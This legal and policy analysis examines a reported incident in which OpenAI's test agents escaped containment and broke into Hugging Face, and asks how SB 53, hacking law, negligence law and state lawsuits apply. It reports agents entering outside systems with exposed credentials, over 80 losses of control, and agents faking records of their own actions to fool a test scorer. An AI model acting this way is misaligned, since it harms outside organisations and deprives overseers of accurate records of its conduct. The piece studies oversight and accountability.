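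The late-May warning may matter more. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. They therefore fixed the faults they could see and let the tests resume.

The outside investigators' report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it offers little evidence of whether OpenAI was careless and could not settle what the company should have known. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, but OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators admitted weighing the risk that a tough report would discourage other companies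 from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

Other incidents make this one look less like a freak accident. OpenAI said in July that its agents had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the same episode, and a few more in other tests. The day before it disclosed its role at Hugging Face, the company reported that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that agents at Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though most are probably much less serious.

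### Was it a critical safety incident?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives four definitions of a critical safety incident. If the intrusion met any one of them, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services.

| Definition | The facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or injury | No injury | Not met |
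| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not met |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury | Not met |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Some deception during a hacking test | Disputable |

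The fourth definition does not require harm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to fake or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records they assessed, agents had succeeded in faking something, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they were not deceiving the company. But OpenAI's staff also rely on those records to learn what a model has done.

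California's AI law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents' first escapes also happened during training, before the July test began.

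The last condition, a materially greater catastrophic risk, gives OpenAI its best defence. The agents were pursuing a test score, and a break-in at one software company is far less serious than a disaster that kills 50 people. However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of faked records. The office later said SB 53 is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A court could disagree, but OpenAI would have a strong argument against a fine if the agency that receives the reports thought none was due.

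If the fourth definition did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If that was 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. If it was when the late-May sightings occurred, the deadline for reporting any deception found then would have passed in mid-June, before the break-in. OpenAI's public announcement would not have replaced a report to the state. The duty to report would also depend on whether the research model passed the law's compute threshold, and OpenAI has said only that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

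SB 53 also imposes duties other than reporting. Even if OpenAI had nothing to report, it could have broken the law by departing from its safety framework or making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Proposals to change the law

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. An audit might have found the weak containment, but an annual one could have missed a fault that appeared in May and caused a break-in by July. The governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

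OpenAI has asked for such an update. On 21 August it called on California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers, and to strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. OpenAI says such measures have been expensive even for itself, so smaller competitors might struggle to pay for them. Still, the proposal is right to cover the period before release, since SB 53 requires reports on individual models only at release.

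A smaller amendment would remove the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the third definition. Companies would then have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, including the Hugging Face intrusion. But the state could receive many reports of trivial escapes, so legislators might limit the duty to cases in which a model reaches someone else's computer. METR has proposed a similar division for investigations, with companies logging all such incidents and examining the most serious in depth.

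### Computer crime and the missing intent

If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, prosecutors would have had a fairly simple case. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute about the same intrusion by a foreign state, he called it a likely criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking.

The act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Some of its offences cover damage that the intruder caused recklessly, or even without carelessness, but the access must still be intentional. California's computer-crime law requires the person to act knowingly and without permission.

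OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack software that the company had set up for the test and was entitled to attack. To convict an employee of breaking into Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have to show that the employee meant the agents to enter a computer without permission. Neither of the August reports suggests that anyone intended this.

Prosecutors usually convict a company by proving that an employee committed the crime while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so this method does not work if no human had the necessary intent. One agent's recorded reasoning included the words "This is arguably unauthorized". That sentence would be powerful evidence of guilt if a human hacker had written it. Coming from a model, it helps to show how the system behaved, but no established rule lets a court treat it as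 the company's state of mind.

A prosecutor could instead point to the staff who saw agents reach the internet in late May. Continuing after that warning might be careless or even reckless, but that is different from intending a break-in. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed that something was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. One team's failure to pass a warning to another would not meet that test unless somebody suppressed the warning on purpose.

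Proof could be easier if a company repeated the same test in the same environment, knowing that its agents would almost certainly attack outsiders again, because it could hardly call the result unexpected. Even then, the case would be less straightforward than one against a person who chose the target.

The act also lets victims sue for certain losses, usually of at least $5,000 within a year, but they too must prove intentional access. Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to sue. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI in the July announcement for collaborating.

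### Negligence and the missing radio

A company can be liable for negligence without intending harm. The injured party has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. A company generally owes a duty to people it could foreseeably injure. OpenAI was testing how well software agents could break into computers, so it could foresee some danger to the owners of other computers.

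It is harder to say what counted as reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat lost its cargo in a storm. The tug had no working radio receiver, so its crew missed the weather warnings. Many other tugs had none either, but the court still held the owner responsible because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Following industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof.

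The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that better isolation for a set of tests costs $2 million. Without it, there is a 5% chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $100 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, so a company that skips the precaution is negligent. Juries rarely do this sum, and nobody has reliable figures for AI agents. The formula mainly helps to explain why a defendant will struggle to justify omitting a cheap precaution against a large loss.

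Published standards can help a court decide which precautions were reasonable. A lawyer might show the jury the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and ask why the company did less than the framework recommends. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards "already carry legal force". That is slightly overstated, because a jury can decide that a standard was too strict, too vague or irrelevant. One co-author works at Hugging Face, but the paper appeared a year before the attack.

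A company's own safety framework can serve as evidence too, since it shows which precautions the company thought possible. The legislature stated in SB 53 that public safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That statement creates no duty by itself, but a plaintiff could cite it. Breaking a specific safety law would be stronger evidence, and in California it can create a presumption of negligence, but no such law governed how OpenAI isolated its agents.

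A plaintiff would emphasise the late-May warning, the July outage and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI could reply that the agents used software flaws nobody knew about, and that its security team had repaired the system before the tests restarted. OpenAI's later improvements would probably not count against it, because courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging such repairs.

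The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. California courts often refuse compensation for negligence that causes financial loss without physical injury or property damage. Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time, investigation and repairs. Whether the intrusion counts as property damage may depend on what the agents changed or destroyed.

### California's lawsuit

Officials in several states acted without waiting for a private claim. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which the company was only using internally. California opened a formal investigation, also in August, and served a subpoena at the end of September (California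 Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of a large number of people.

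Neither law requires Bonta to prove that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. To prove a fraudulent practice, he has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. He alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and broke its own internal policies. The "unlawful" part of the statute also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could be relevant.

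The nuisance claim has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes even though they knew it was hazardous. OpenAI can argue that its case is different because the lead was already on people's walls, while the danger from its tests comes mostly from break-ins that may never happen.

The most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint describes attacks on code databases, information websites and a foreign government's health databases. But the figure does not show how many cases were serious, because it might include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as ones that broke into a company. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had found "a small number of cases" in which models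 used exposed login details elsewhere. Both statements may be true, because they may count different things and OpenAI was still investigating in July.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even an official with legal power to demand records had trouble learning what had happened. But a company can have legitimate reasons to contest a subpoena or redact secrets, and a judge has not yet decided whether OpenAI withheld more than it was entitled to.

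Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants an order against unfair practices, repayment of money people lost and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counts:

80 losses of control × $2,500 = $200,000

1,000,000 misled customers × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

Both lines are illustrations, not figures from the complaint. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require specific monitoring or containment during tests, which SB 53 does not.

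OpenAI said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it had published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but the tugboat case shows that a common practice can still be careless. The independent report also helps OpenAI little, because its authors had agreed not to examine how the company investigated the incident. By early December, no court had ruled on whether any of California's allegations were true.

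### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the intrusion. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, including negligence, public nuisance and breaches of the state's consumer-protection law. The suit is mainly about ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence while OpenAI falsely assured people that the chatbot was safe. Florida wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

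Florida has also asked for a court order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would need something close to prior approval, which no American frontier AI statute requires. The order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to decide, without a technical agency to consult, which safeguards were independent enough. A judge might hesitate to restrict all development in a case mostly about harm from one product.

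The FTC is also investigating. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. To prove a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach in 2015. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable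 security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order requiring an AI company to contain its agents "adequately" could fail for the same reason.

### If a pathogen had escaped

The rules for an escaped pathogen depend on the organism and on who pays for the work.

| Event | Who must be told | How fast | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed agent escapes from a registered laboratory | Federal Select Agent Program | Immediately | Federal inspectors |
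| A federally funded experiment unexpectedly makes a pathogen more dangerous | The institution and the funding agency | 24 hours | The scientist must stop at once |
| An unlisted virus escapes from a private laboratory without federal money | Federal workplace regulator, if a worker dies or is admitted to hospital because of it | 8 hours for a death, 24 for a hospital admission | Mainly the company, or local health officials |
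| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Nobody under SB 53, on the state's reading | No deadline | OpenAI, or a judge |

An agent's first unauthorised internet connection, on 26 May, was OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a listed pathogen getting past a laboratory's primary barriers. It came eight weeks before the company's public disclosure. An immediate report could have brought in inspectors with the power to suspend the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. California's attorney general has to ask a judge to order a suspension, and he filed his suit almost four months after the disclosure. But a private laboratory working with an unlisted virus might have no more duty to report an escape than OpenAI had, unless a worker became seriously ill.

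An escaped virus can keep spreading after the laboratory closes, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents and restrict access to the model. That is a reason to accept a longer reporting deadline for AI incidents, provided the developer can shut everything down. It would not apply if a model had copied its own weights to computers outside the company. But early notice helps the people under attack. Hugging Face's security team had to investigate and contain the intrusion without knowing that the agents came from OpenAI.
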